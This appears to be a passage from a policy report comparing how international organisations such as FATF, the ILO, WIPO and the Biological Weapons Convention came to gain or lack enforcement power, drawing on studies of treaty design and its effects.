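In 2000 the members of FATF judged only non-members, many of them small islands. FATF has since listed members too. Turkey was on the grey list from 2021 to 2024, and South Africa from 2023 until October 2025. The United States has never been on either list, although FATF found in 2016 that it failed the standard for identifying companies' real owners. In March 2025 the American Treasury exempted domestic companies from a new duty to report their real owners. FATF can reply that failing one recommendation doesn't trigger a review for any country.

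FATF (2024) announced new criteria that prioritise reviews of its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above 10 billion dollars. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British research institute, wanted FATF to go further, and in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) he called for higher standards for the financial centres that still handle illicit money.

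Another complaint is that governments pass laws to get off the list and then don't apply them. FATF was already worried about this in 2001, and since 2013 it has rated countries' results separately from their laws. Its new round of evaluations gives more weight to results, and it adopted the first reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF 2025). Each country now receives a list of the most important improvements and has three years to make them.

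There is much better evidence that FATF can change laws than that those laws reduce money laundering. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), published by the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, a group of public authorities, banks and civil society organizations, estimates that compliance costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It also reports that confiscations remain small and that nobody measures how much crime the rules prevent.

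Banks also turn away customers who have done nothing wrong. A charity sending small sums to a war zone brings in little revenue and could expose its bank to a large fine. In 2025 FATF changed its standards to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. FATF (2026) reports a further change that June, requiring that financial sanctions not block money and goods for humanitarian aid. These changes remove an excuse for refusing charities, but a bank that loses money on an account can still close it.

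The 2024 criteria make a review of the poorest countries less likely unless FATF sees a significant risk, and allow these countries up to two years of observation instead of one. FATF expects the criteria to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. Because the criteria don't apply to evaluations from the previous round, they had changed little by June 2026, when seven of the 22 countries on the grey list were among the UN's least developed.

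### Control of the banks that others need

FATF's founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Germany and Switzerland, whose banks handled much of the world's cross-border money. Each government could warn its own banks about the Bahamas without that country's consent, just as the United States restricted foreign airlines on its own authority. FATF added coordination and a common standard, which made the warnings look less arbitrary. Copying the model in another field, including AI, would require control over something that other countries need as badly as access to those banks.

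The Western banks that imposed the penalty also lost little by giving up business in Nauru, and their own regulators gave them a reason to do so. WHO's members, by contrast, would have had to punish governments they depended on for trade and news of outbreaks.

FATF's record fits part of what Downs recommends, since a small group moved first and other countries joined later. But its rules were not binding, and it could penalise countries that had never accepted them. Chayes and Chayes could point to the action plans and expert advice, which helped governments that wanted to comply but lacked the staff. Neither theory covers private firms in much detail, although banks do most of the enforcing.

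FATF's lists are less effective against a country that members hesitate to cut off. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, and the suspension was still in force in June 2026. Ukraine has repeatedly asked for stronger action, but FATF decides by consensus and has put Russia on neither list. Blacklisting could also do little further harm to Iran, because American sanctions had already shut most of its banks out of the dollar system.

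## Labour, intellectual property and biological weapons: enforcement unused, moved or never created

FATF could hurt countries even though it had no treaty behind it. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has had treaties since 1919 and a clause for acting against members that break them, but it has invoked that clause only three times. In intellectual property, governments obtained strong enforcement by giving it to a different organisation from the one that administered the existing treaties. Governments agreed on a complete ban on biological weapons in 1972 but never set up an organisation to carry out inspections.

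### A labour organisation that relied on publicity

Sauer (2014), in *International Labour Organization (ILO)*, describes three designs discussed at the Paris Peace Conference. In the first, an international parliament would pass labour laws that every member had to carry out. In the second, its laws would bind each member unless the national parliament decided otherwise within a year, much like WHO's later opt-out procedure. Delegates chose the third and weakest design, in which the organisation proposes rules and each state decides whether to accept them.

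The British minister George Barnes presented the plan on 11 April 1919. He admitted that he used to have more faith in penalties, but said states would not accept orders from a higher authority. According to the minutes in Office of the Historian's *Preliminary Peace Conference, Protocol No. 4, Plenary Session of April 11, 1919* (1919), he concluded that penalties must stay "well in the background" and expected the plan to rely mainly on inquiries and publicity.

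Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the ILO's yearly conference. They vote individually, and a two-thirds majority can adopt a convention. A convention binds only the states that ratify it, but every member must put it before its parliament or another competent authority and report on its law and practice. Ratifying states can't add reservations. The ILO had adopted 189 conventions by 2014.

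Two committees have supervised the conventions since 1926. A committee of independent experts comments on governments' reports, and a committee of the conference then questions some of the governments in public. The Governing Body, the ILO's executive council, can appoint a commission of inquiry for serious complaints, which investigates and can find a breach. This gives the ILO level 3 authority.

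If a member state ignores the recommendations of an ILO commission of inquiry, Article 33 of the ILO's constitution lets the Governing Body recommend action to the conference. The 1919 text mentioned economic measures, but in 1946 members replaced this with a vaguer reference to whatever action seemed wise. The ILO can therefore endorse a penalty but can't oblige any member to impose one.

### Myanmar, Belarus and Myanmar again

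Myanmar ratified the convention against forced labour in 1955. A commission of inquiry reported in 1998 that forced labour there was widespread and systematic, and in June 2000 the conference used Article 33 for the first time. It gave the military government until the end of November to comply. The Governing Body then let the measures take effect, with Russia, China, Malaysia and India voting against, according to IndustriALL, a global union federation. The ILO asked governments, employers and unions to ensure that their dealings with Myanmar did not support forced labour, but it did not order sanctions.

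Myanmar accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and a procedure for victims' complaints in 2007. The ILO dropped some measures in June 2012 and the rest a year later, after Myanmar passed laws against forced labour, as VietnamPlus' *ILO lifts remaining sanctions on Myanmar* reports. It is hard to say how much Article 33 contributed, because the United States and the European Union had their own sanctions on Myanmar and the main legal reforms came only after the generals installed a nominally civilian government in 2011. The ILO had at least given that government a precise list of what to change.

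Belarus is a less ambiguous failure. A commission of inquiry told it in 2004 to stop interfering with independent unions. The European Union withdrew Belarus's trade preferences in 2007 because it had not complied, but the government did not change its policy. It went on to imprison union leaders and dissolve the independent unions in 2022. On 12 June 2023 the conference invoked Article 33 by 301 votes to 54, with 108 abstentions (Salidarnast's *The ILC adopted a resolution on Belarus* (2023)). This was the first use of the article over freedom of association.

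Three years later Belarus had still not accepted the ILO's missions. The European Union's diplomatic service stated in *ILC114* (EEAS, 2026) that almost 850 people were still detained on political grounds, after the recent release of 250 political prisoners. Bart (2026), in *Belarusian trade union representatives discuss implementation of ILO Article 33 in Oslo*, reported no fundamental change inside the country. The releases are weak evidence that Article 33 worked, because Belarus had freed earlier groups in 2025 as part of deals in which the United States eased sanctions on its airline and potash exports.

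The ILO used Article 33 against Myanmar again in June 2025, four years after a military coup. China, Russia, Belarus and Laos objected, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *The ILO Invocation of Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025), which calls the article a non-binding tool of soft power. Myanmar's labour ministry said the decision would not affect any business (Eleven Myanmar, *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses*, 2025). A year later, IndustriALL (2026) was still asking governments for sanctions. The ILO asked members to report by 21 September 2026 on what they had done, so it was relying on self-reporting even from the governments meant to put pressure on Myanmar.

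Members have reasons to avoid trade sanctions. A country that stops buying Myanmar's clothes loses a cheap supplier, and the workers it wants to protect may lose their jobs. Fulcrum's *The International Labour Organisation has new options to push Myanmar's regime* suggests that the risk to jobs may explain why few people have called for broad economic sanctions, and considers travel bans and asset freezes on named people less harmful.

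The ILO also depends on governments it may have to criticise. The United States, which paid a quarter of the ILO's budget, left in 1977 and returned in 1980. It had accused the organisation of tolerating Soviet abuses while condemning Israel and South Africa, according to Blanpain, Bisom-Rapp and colleagues (2012), in *The International Labour Organization and International Labor Standards*.

### Influence without penalties

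The ILO does most of its work without using Article 33. In 1984 an ILO inquiry reported that Poland had violated freedom of association by dissolving the union Solidarność. Blanpain and colleagues cite scholars who say the ILO's role in protecting Polish unions is widely acknowledged. Poland gave notice that it would leave the organisation but then stayed, which suggests that the finding mattered to the government. The government legalised Solidarność again in 1989, though by then it also faced strikes and an economic crisis, and the Soviet Union had stopped propping up its allies.

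National courts and trade agreements also use ILO conventions. The main convention on freedom of association, from 1948, has 158 ratifications. It doesn't mention strikes, but the ILO's experts had long interpreted it as protecting the right to strike. Employers disputed the experts' authority to interpret the convention and blocked the conference committee's 2012 review of individual countries. After failing to settle the dispute internally, the Governing Body referred it to the International Court of Justice in November 2023 (Fietta's *ICJ renders its Advisory Opinion on the Right to Strike* (2026)). In May 2026 the court decided, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike, but it did not define the right's exact scope (UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026)).

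The opinion is advisory, but the labour lawyer Paul van der Heijden thinks it will help workers when their employers take them to court (PBS's *International Court of Justice says workers' right to strike is protected*). Chayes and Chayes would count that effect as success. But it depends on judges who can rule against the powerful, so the opinion does little for union leaders in Belarus.

In 1998 the ILO's members declared that all of them must respect four basic principles, including the abolition of child labour, even if they had not ratified the relevant conventions. They also declared that labour standards should not be used for protectionist trade purposes. The follow-up to the declaration is promotional.

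### Intellectual property moves to the trade system

The Paris Convention of 1883 covers patents and trade marks, and the Berne Convention of 1886 covers copyright. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) has administered both since 1970. They are binding, but Wolters Kluwer's *TRIPS in Dispute* notes that international law had no proper way to enforce such treaties. One government could in principle sue another at the International Court of Justice, unless the other had opted out, but none ever sued. The Paris Convention also imposed few obligations. It did not set a minimum length for patents or require countries to grant them on medicines.

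American drug, software and film companies wanted stricter rules, but WIPO was a poor place to get them because each member had one vote and developing countries were in the majority. Those countries had spent the early 1980s trying to loosen the Paris Convention. South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025) explains that they knew they were behind in science and technology, and that today's rich countries, including the United States, had industrialised partly by imitation.

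The United States and its allies therefore put intellectual property on the agenda of the Uruguay Round in 1986. This is a standard example of forum shifting, in which states move an issue to a body whose powers or membership suit them better. *Enforcing TRIPS* (2008) attributes the choice to GATT's stronger dispute settlement, but that explains only part of it, because a losing government could still block a GATT ruling in 1986. The trade round also let rich countries offer something in return.

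Suppose a country that exports medicines gains 10 units from strong patents and a country that imports them loses 6. If they negotiate only about patents, the importer refuses. In a trade round, the exporter can also open its clothing market, which loses it 3 and gains the importer 8. Both then sign, because the exporter gains 7 overall and the importer gains 2. The exporter can offer less if it threatens trade sanctions. If the importer would lose 5 from sanctions by refusing, it will accept the patents in return for any concession worth more than 1.

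The United States used both methods. It raised duties on Brazilian goods in 1988 because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines, and it agreed to phase out quotas on clothing imports. However, negotiators' accounts collected in *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, 2015) describe shifting alliances across the divide between rich and poor countries.

The result was the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) of 1994. It requires patents of at least 20 years in nearly every field of technology, and WTO members can authorise retaliation against a country that breaks it. The United States soon won a case against India for not setting up a proper way to file patent applications for medicines, and India changed its law in 1999. This combination of deep rules and penalties fits Downs's theory.

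WIPO gained none of this power. In WIPO's defence, the Wilson Center's *WIPO AWOL* points out that WIPO treaties supply much of the content of TRIPS, which incorporates most of the Paris and Berne rules. WIPO also runs a successful system for international patent applications. But the governments that wanted enforcement lacked the votes to create it at WIPO and had little to offer there in exchange for support, so a century of experience with the subject did not help WIPO gain enforcement power.

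Moving the rules did not solve every problem either. *Enforcing TRIPS* found that governments brought far fewer disputes after the first five years. *TRIPS and Its Achilles' Heel* (2011) argues that the agreement's weak point is its provisions on domestic enforcement. In 2009, for example, a WTO panel ruled that the United States had not proved that China's thresholds for prosecuting counterfeiters were too high. The WTO's troubles also affect TRIPS. Frederick Abbott's *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World* (2025) argues that the WTO's role has eroded for two decades, and faster under President Trump's second administration.

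Several rich countries also wanted to bring labour standards into the WTO. Trade ministers refused at their 1996 meeting in Singapore and left the subject to the ILO. Developing countries suspected protectionism, with reason, and few large companies lobbied for enforceable labour rights the way they had for patents.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 and has more than 180 parties, but it set up no organisation to enforce it. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

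Governments left inspection out of the Biological Weapons Convention because the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, and insisting on them would have prevented an agreement. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and Western governments thought the weapons had little military value, so a ban without inspection seemed an acceptable risk.

That guess was wrong about the Soviet Union. Wasil and colleagues report that its secret Biopreparat programme ran from 1973, employed more than 50,000 people and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Other countries learned the scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

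The parties first responded by asking one another for voluntary yearly reports on laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks. These reports, requested since 1987, put the convention at level 1. A group of experts began studying possible inspection measures in 1991, and a second group began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. The protocol would have created an organisation to collect declarations, visit sites and investigate suspected breaches.

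In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the talks collapsed. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that a country could still cheat by hiding major work at sites it did not have to declare. The American government also feared that inspectors would expose companies' trade secrets. Meeting both objections was hard because broader inspections would catch more cheating but also expose more secrets. American opposition was the immediate cause of the failure, but other governments still disagreed about export controls, so the protocol might have failed anyway.

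Biology also makes inspection harder. The IAEA can compare a plant's nuclear material with its records, but a gram of bacteria that doubles every half hour could grow to a tonne in ten hours if it had enough nutrients. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect because an arsenal usually needs tonnes of material, and governments agreed on a much stronger treaty for them.

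| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Convention in force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Permanent staff | A support unit, with three people at first | An organisation with its own inspectors |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes |
| Inspections on demand | None | At short notice, and the state cannot refuse |
| Response to a breach | Complaint to the Security Council | Members can suspend rights, recommend sanctions or go to the Security Council |

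Inspectors have not guaranteed compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, and members suspended some of its rights only in 2021. No government has used its right to demand an inspection of another member. But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could at least investigate Syria and publish its findings.

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention created its support unit in 2006. The unit organises meetings and handles the yearly reports but has no power to question them. Without a stronger institution, governments also interpret the treaty for themselves. *BWC Article X* (2025) gives the example of the duty to cooperate on peaceful biology, where each party decides what the duty requires. Importing countries say export controls violate this duty, while exporting countries insist on their right to refuse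 a sale.

### The talks in December 2026

Governments returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. Its draft would create a mechanism for scientific advice and another for international cooperation, and enlarge the support unit. In February 2026 delegates agreed on the paragraph about the unit's new role but left the staff numbers blank, according to CBW Events (2026), a reporting service on these talks. For verification, the draft provides only for another working group.

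By the end of August delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text. The figure overstates their progress, because any government can withdraw its agreement to a paragraph until all of them accept the whole text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that some delegations rejected wording in the formal session that they had accepted informally. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

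The group's final week of talks opened on 7 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and that artificial intelligence was making biological weapons easier to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Anything the group agrees on will go to a review conference in 2027. The following conference is due in 2032.

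Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. It probably deserves some, since no government now openly claims a right to such weapons. But biological weapons are hard to control and could infect the attacker's own population, so many governments may not have wanted them anyway. The convention did not stop the Soviet Union, a powerful state that wanted them.

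Banning biological weapons before agreeing on inspection also weakened the supporters of inspection. The NPT, by contrast, made inspection part of the original bargain. Parties to the biological convention already have whatever protection the ban gives, so a government that dislikes inspection loses little by refusing it, and under the consensus rule a single government can block it. Some delegates have privately begun to wonder whether to pursue investigations of alleged attacks under the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession, so it would give inspectors no reason to look for a hidden stockpile.

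## What the cases share and what studies of many treaties add

The table shows when twelve international bodies and treaties reached each stage of enforcement. The founding year is the year an organisation opened or, for a treaty without an organisation, the year governments adopted the text. A binding rule counts only if it set a precise duty, and later rules count from the year they took effect.

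| Body or treaty | Founded | First binding rule | First independent check | First penalty | Trigger for the main change | Who applies the penalty | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT and WTO | 1948 | At founding | 1950s, by panels | Early 1950s, authorised but never used | American threat of sanctions, 1988–89 | The winning government | Level 4 among 62 members; elsewhere the loser can block |
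| WHO | 1948 | 1952 | 2016, voluntary | None | SARS, 2003 | Nobody | Level 1, or 2 with consent |
| ICAO | 1947 | At founding | 1996, voluntary; 1999, mandatory | None by ICAO | Crashes and American audits, 1990–96 | Governments that admit foreign airlines | Level 2 audits; stronger powers rarely used |
| IMO | 1958 | Inherited | 2005, voluntary scheme; 2016, mandatory | None by the IMO | ICAO's example | Ports | Level 2; carbon price delayed |
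| IAEA | 1957 | 1970 | 1959, by consent | 1994 | Soviet support, 1963; Iraq, 1991 | Mostly the Security Council | Level 3; vetoes likely to stop sanctions |
| Ozone treaties | 1985 | 1989 | Occasional expert visits only | 1995 | Antarctic ozone loss and new substitutes | Other parties | Level 4 |
| Climate treaties | 1992 | 2005 | By 2008, expert review | 2008 | The ozone treaties' example, 1995 | Nobody since Kyoto's targets ended | Level 2 and part of 3 |
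| CITES | 1973 | At founding | After 1979, by committee | By 1991 | Careless permits | Members that stop trade | Level 4 |
| FATF | 1989 | None | Early 1990s | 2001 | G7 complaint, 1998 | Banks and their regulators | Level 4 |
| ILO | 1919 | At founding | 1926, of reports only | 2000 | Forced labour in Myanmar, 1998 | Members, if they choose | Level 3 and a weak form of 4 |
| WIPO | 1970 | Inherited | None | None | Move to the trade round, 1986 | WTO members | No enforcement role |
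| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | At founding | None | None | No change yet | Nobody | Level 1 |

### How long enforcement took

Seven of the twelve bodies have authorised or applied a penalty. GATT took about four years from its founding and the ILO took 81, but four of the seven took 16 years or less. These figures understate the delay because they leave out the five bodies that have never done either.

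The median wait across all twelve cases, including them, is at least 45 years. When the cases are ordered by length of wait, the median is halfway between the sixth and the seventh. The sixth is the IAEA, which opened in 1957 and suspended aid to North Korea in 1994, 37 years later. The seventh wait is at least 54 years, because the Biological Weapons Convention has gone that long without a penalty and the other remaining cases have all gone longer. The midpoint between 37 and 54 years is 45.5 years.

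Independent checks also came late in organisations with worldwide membership. The IMO took 47 years to adopt even a voluntary scheme, ICAO took 49 and WHO took 68. The IAEA was much faster, but only because it began with states that had agreed to inspection.

Four of the twelve bodies started with neither precise binding rules nor the power to make them: the IAEA, FATF, and the ozone and climate conventions. All four later penalised a country, but only three of the other eight did: GATT, CITES and the ILO. This difference probably reflects which bodies people remember, rather than an advantage in founding a body before settling its rules. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, for example, dates from 1989, like FATF, and also began without binding rules. It still has no power to punish anyone, so it seldom appears in lists of enforcement cases.

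### Five possible causes

A crisis often explains when a body gained authority, though a crisis can also lead to negotiations that achieve very little. WHO's new regulations followed SARS, and the IAEA widened its inspections after the discoveries in Iraq. But COVID-19 killed far more people than SARS and produced only a committee that is not allowed to punish anyone. The exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme led to ten years of talks but no inspectors. FATF and CITES began to penalise countries without any comparable emergency.

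Backing by the strongest states better explains which bodies gained enforcement authority. The United States pushed for the WTO's automatic rulings, FATF's lists and the patent rules in TRIPS, and inspections of nuclear plants spread once the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted them. American opposition blocked the biological weapons protocol, disabled the Appellate Body and helped to stall the shipping fee. But support from a great power isn't enough, since the United States and the European Union both wanted a strong compliance mechanism at WHO and didn't get one. Kyoto's penalties show that a treaty can reach level 4 without the United States, at least for a while.

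WHO did not control anything that other countries needed and that its members could withhold without much harm to themselves. Most of the penalties that hurt a country denied it access to banks, ports, air routes or markets. Penalties can also hurt the countries that impose them. This matters as much as the harm to the target, and it gave the ILO's members a reason to avoid trade sanctions on Myanmar.

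This explanation can't account for why audits began in the 1990s, since airlines already needed American airports in 1950. It is also easy to apply with hindsight, because almost every country needs something from another. A fair test would have to define in advance what a country can withhold with little harm to itself but great harm to others.

Opt-out rule-making has the weakest link to enforcement. WHO, ICAO and the IMO use it, and none has penalised a state. FATF and GATT penalised states or authorised penalties without it. CITES uses it to update its lists of protected species, but its trade suspensions come from committee recommendations. The procedure produces binding text quickly, and the IMO's members used it to make audits compulsory, but it doesn't make governments willing to punish one another.

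### Trust and the European Court of Human Rights

The fifth candidate is trust built by practice, and its best example is the European Court of Human Rights. By 1970, twenty years after governments adopted the convention, the court had issued nine judgments. Bodansky and Diringer quote an observer who called it a "sleeping beauty, frequently referred to but without much impact".

The founders of the European Convention on Human Rights had made its strongest provisions optional. A state could join without accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction or the right of individuals to file complaints against it. This let reluctant governments sign without forcing the others to drop those provisions. As the court decided cases, more states opted in and more people complained, until every member had accepted both provisions. In the 1990s governments abolished the separate commission that had also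 handled complaints and created a single court. Bodansky and Diringer argue that this reform mostly confirmed in law what two decades of practice had already established.

The sequence fits their explanation, but Europe also changed over those decades. Greece, Portugal and Spain became democracies in the 1970s, and after 1989 the new governments of Eastern Europe had their own reasons to accept an outside court. Some may have cared more about proving they belonged in Europe than about the court's record.

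Trust also does not explain the timing in other cases. GATT's members chose to keep the veto over rulings in 1988 and gave it up in the 1994 agreements, after the American threat. The Appellate Body had an even fuller record than GATT's panels, and the United States objected to that record. Practice gives governments a procedure they can make compulsory, but it also shows a dissatisfied government how that procedure may harm its interests.

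### Depth and penalties in 50 environmental agreements

Twelve well-known cases can't show what usually happens, but several researchers have studied larger samples. Downs and two colleagues read 50 environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five used phrases such as "appropriate action" that were too vague to classify. Ten, or 20 percent, explicitly mentioned sanctions or a procedure for imposing them, fines, or enforcement under domestic law.

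They then scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth of cooperation. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in enforcement therefore account statistically for about 55% of the differences in depth (0.74 squared). This result is hard to reconcile with the managerial school's view that formal penalties hardly matter.

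Downs calls the depth score "admittedly crude". It measures how much behavior had changed since governments signed, not how much they had promised to change. Suppose two treaties each require a 30 percent cut in pollution. Pollution falls 30 percent under the one with penalties and 5 percent under the one without. Downs's method would score the first as much deeper, although both required the same cut. The correlation could mean that governments attach penalties to demanding treaties, or that penalties make treaties work. The score may also include changes that cheaper technology would have brought anyway.

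A comparison of different agreements also cannot show that any one of them gained enforcement as it deepened. Downs expected agreements to develop this way but knew of no dataset that could test it systematically. His evidence was the Uruguay Round and the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, in which European governments deepened their cooperation and strengthened the European Court of Justice at the same time. Both examples are informative, but they come from trade and economic integration, where penalties are easiest to arrange.

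### Starting with a committed few

Downs used the same 50 agreements to compare two ways of starting. Fourteen began broad and weak, as the transformational school recommends. Seven began with fewer states and much stronger enforcement, and admitted other states later.

On Downs's depth scale, the median agreement in the small-start group was 53 percent deeper than the median broad one. Nearly a third of the broad agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. Small groups often agree on more because their members are alike, but the difference in depth remained after Downs controlled for size. Membership in the small agreements also grew by an average of 308 percent, which would take a group of ten to about 41.

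The average covers only seven agreements, so one that expanded enormously could pull it up. The membership figures also aren't directly comparable, because a treaty that starts with nearly every state cannot grow by 308 percent. And the test measures how deep each agreement had become, not its progress from year to year. Still, it is evidence against the claim that strong enforcement keeps new members away for good.

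Downs, Rocke and Barsoom developed the idea into a formal model of how such groups expand. In a simplified example, five states would like to cut pollution by 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent respectively. Any change to the agreed cut needs everyone's consent.

- If all five found the body together, the least willing state holds out for 10 percent. Raising the figure later needs that state's consent.
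- If the first three start alone, they can agree on 30 percent. The fourth state joins when cheaper technology or access to the members' markets makes 30 percent worthwhile. It might still prefer 20, but it can't lower the figure without the others' consent.

The veto protects whatever rule the founders agreed on, strict or weak. This is one way a first rule can become entrenched, and it gives founders a reason to care about that rule even if they expect to revise it.

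The approach works only if the founders gain something worthwhile without the missing states. Downs thought the treaty against land mines met this condition because many countries that suffered from mines were ready to sign. An agreement among developing countries not to research missile defences would have achieved almost nothing. Legitimacy is another difficulty. Bodansky and Diringer recall that governments questioned the right of a few countries to manage Antarctica, though they also credit the small membership with helping the Antarctic Treaty work.

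In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues examined whether stricter treaties deter states from joining, using ratifications of more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on ratification, while promises of assistance and procedures for settling disputes attracted members. This suggests that a treaty could include inspections from the start without losing members. However, the sample contains only treaties that governments managed to conclude, and negotiators may have already removed the clauses that would have driven countries away.

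### Do treaties work without enforcement?

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a review they published with colleagues in 2022. It covered 224 studies of the effects of treaties in six fields. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced the intended results. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security), the reviewers found no measurable benefit overall.

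Enforcement measures, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design choice that seemed to help in those five fields. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. If that holds generally, a body at level 1 or 2 may do much less good than Chayes and Chayes hoped.

The result rests on a conversion that makes very different studies comparable. For each estimate, the researchers used

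z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

where the standard error measures how imprecise the estimate is. If a treaty cuts pollution by 4 percent and the standard error is 2, z is 2. If a larger study finds the same 4 percent with a standard error of 1, z is 4. The treaty has done no more good in the second case, but the evidence for its effect is stronger. A pooled figure of this kind is better at showing whether an effect exists than how large it is. An average across environmental treaties can also hide a success such as the ozone agreements.

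Findings about human rights treaties can depend heavily on the research method. *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties* reports that large statistical studies have broadly found little or no effect from the treaties, and sometimes a decline in respect for rights, but that these studies' methods are controversial. Case studies of how local activists use the treaties tend to be more positive.

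Two other findings from the 2022 review are relevant to setting up a new body. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because drafters weakened the text to satisfy everyone. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves influence governments. Downs might answer that governments sign treaties that require only what they have already decided to do.

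### Who gets the power to punish

In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos studied a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, which avoids the usual focus on famous treaties. The sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security. Just over half of the agreements provide for some monitoring, which may be only self-reporting, and about half have a procedure for settling disputes.

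Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements contain formal punishment clauses. The share is much lower among environmental and security agreements, which fits Downs's count of ten in 50. The human rights figure is surprising because the 2022 review found no measurable benefit from such treaties overall. A clause authorising punishment may have little effect if no government wants to use it, as the ILO's members found with Article 33.

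Koremenos also reports that the average agreement does not create a new intergovernmental body. When an agreement provides for punishment, it usually assigns the task to an existing organisation. This is the best statistical support for founding a body early, because the body will already exist if states later want penalties. But states may choose a body that does not specialise in the subject. Rich countries took patents to the trade system instead of WIPO, and the nuclear inspectors rely on the Security Council for sanctions.

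### Authority over time

The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks lead the main effort to follow international organisations year by year. In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (2014), they distinguish two ways for states to give up control. States can delegate decisions to international staff or judges, or they can pool authority by deciding together without a national veto, as the ozone treaties' members do when they tighten limits by vote. Hooghe and Marks expect more delegation in larger organisations with broader tasks, where cooperation is harder to manage. Pooling depends on whether governments will give up the veto.

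Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring International Authority*, scored 76 organisations on both measures for each year from 1950, or their founding if later, to 2010. Lenz (2018), in *Scale, Community and the Design of International Organisations*, covers the same period and number of organisations and reports that about four in five changed their structure of authority. Change is therefore normal, but the figure includes losses as well as gains. The scores also cover several kinds of decision, so an organisation's score can rise because it gained authority over its budget, even if it gained no power to punish a state.

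Lenz proposes two pressures behind the changes. An organisation that takes on more subjects needs more authority to handle them, while public controversy can hold its authority back. WHO has faced both since 2020. *Discovering cooperation* (Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, 2022) traces the changes back to the founding contract. It proposes that an open-ended contract lets members discover new areas of cooperation, and that this affects whether delegation grows, stays the same or declines. If so, an early body with a broad purpose would have a better chance of gaining authority than one with a fixed list of tasks. But the Appellate Body's critics would say that its judges discovered new areas of cooperation when that should have been left to members.

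### Organisations that meet and do nothing

A body can also survive for decades without gaining authority. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. All had a secretariat and aimed to promote free trade among their members. She classified about 52 percent as alive, 38 percent as zombies and 10 percent as dead.

An organisation counted as dead in any year when the standard yearbook of international organisations omitted it or listed it as inactive. For the rest, Gray used a gravity model, the method Bearce and colleagues applied to GATT, to predict how much the members should trade. She then calculated

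trade gap = actual trade − predicted trade

If an organisation met regularly but its members traded 8 billion dollars' worth of goods when the model predicted 10 billion, she classed it as a zombie. With trade of 11 billion, she would have classed it as alive.

The Arab Maghreb Union shows how long such a condition can last. Five North African states founded it in the late 1980s, and it went dormant within months, though it held meetings until 1994. An attempt to revive it failed in 2001, and it did not meet in full again until 2012. Elsewhere, governments relaunched stagnant organisations under new names without changing much else.

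Gray argues that staff explain much of the difference. Organisations did better when they had the freedom to carry out policy and a headquarters where talented people wanted to live. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively well off. The secretariat struggled to fill senior posts as crime rose and the economy fell behind. GATT's experience supports her argument, since its panels became more persuasive after the secretariat hired lawyers. Staff quality can't be the whole explanation, because expert staff at WHO have not persuaded members to let them punish anyone.

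The zombie label can be misleading when an organisation changes its purpose. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade but built what many observers consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. In a later policy brief, Gray treats change as a separate category from life, stagnation, and decline or death, and compares each organisation's meetings and activities with those in its own past.

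### Missing cases and missing comparisons

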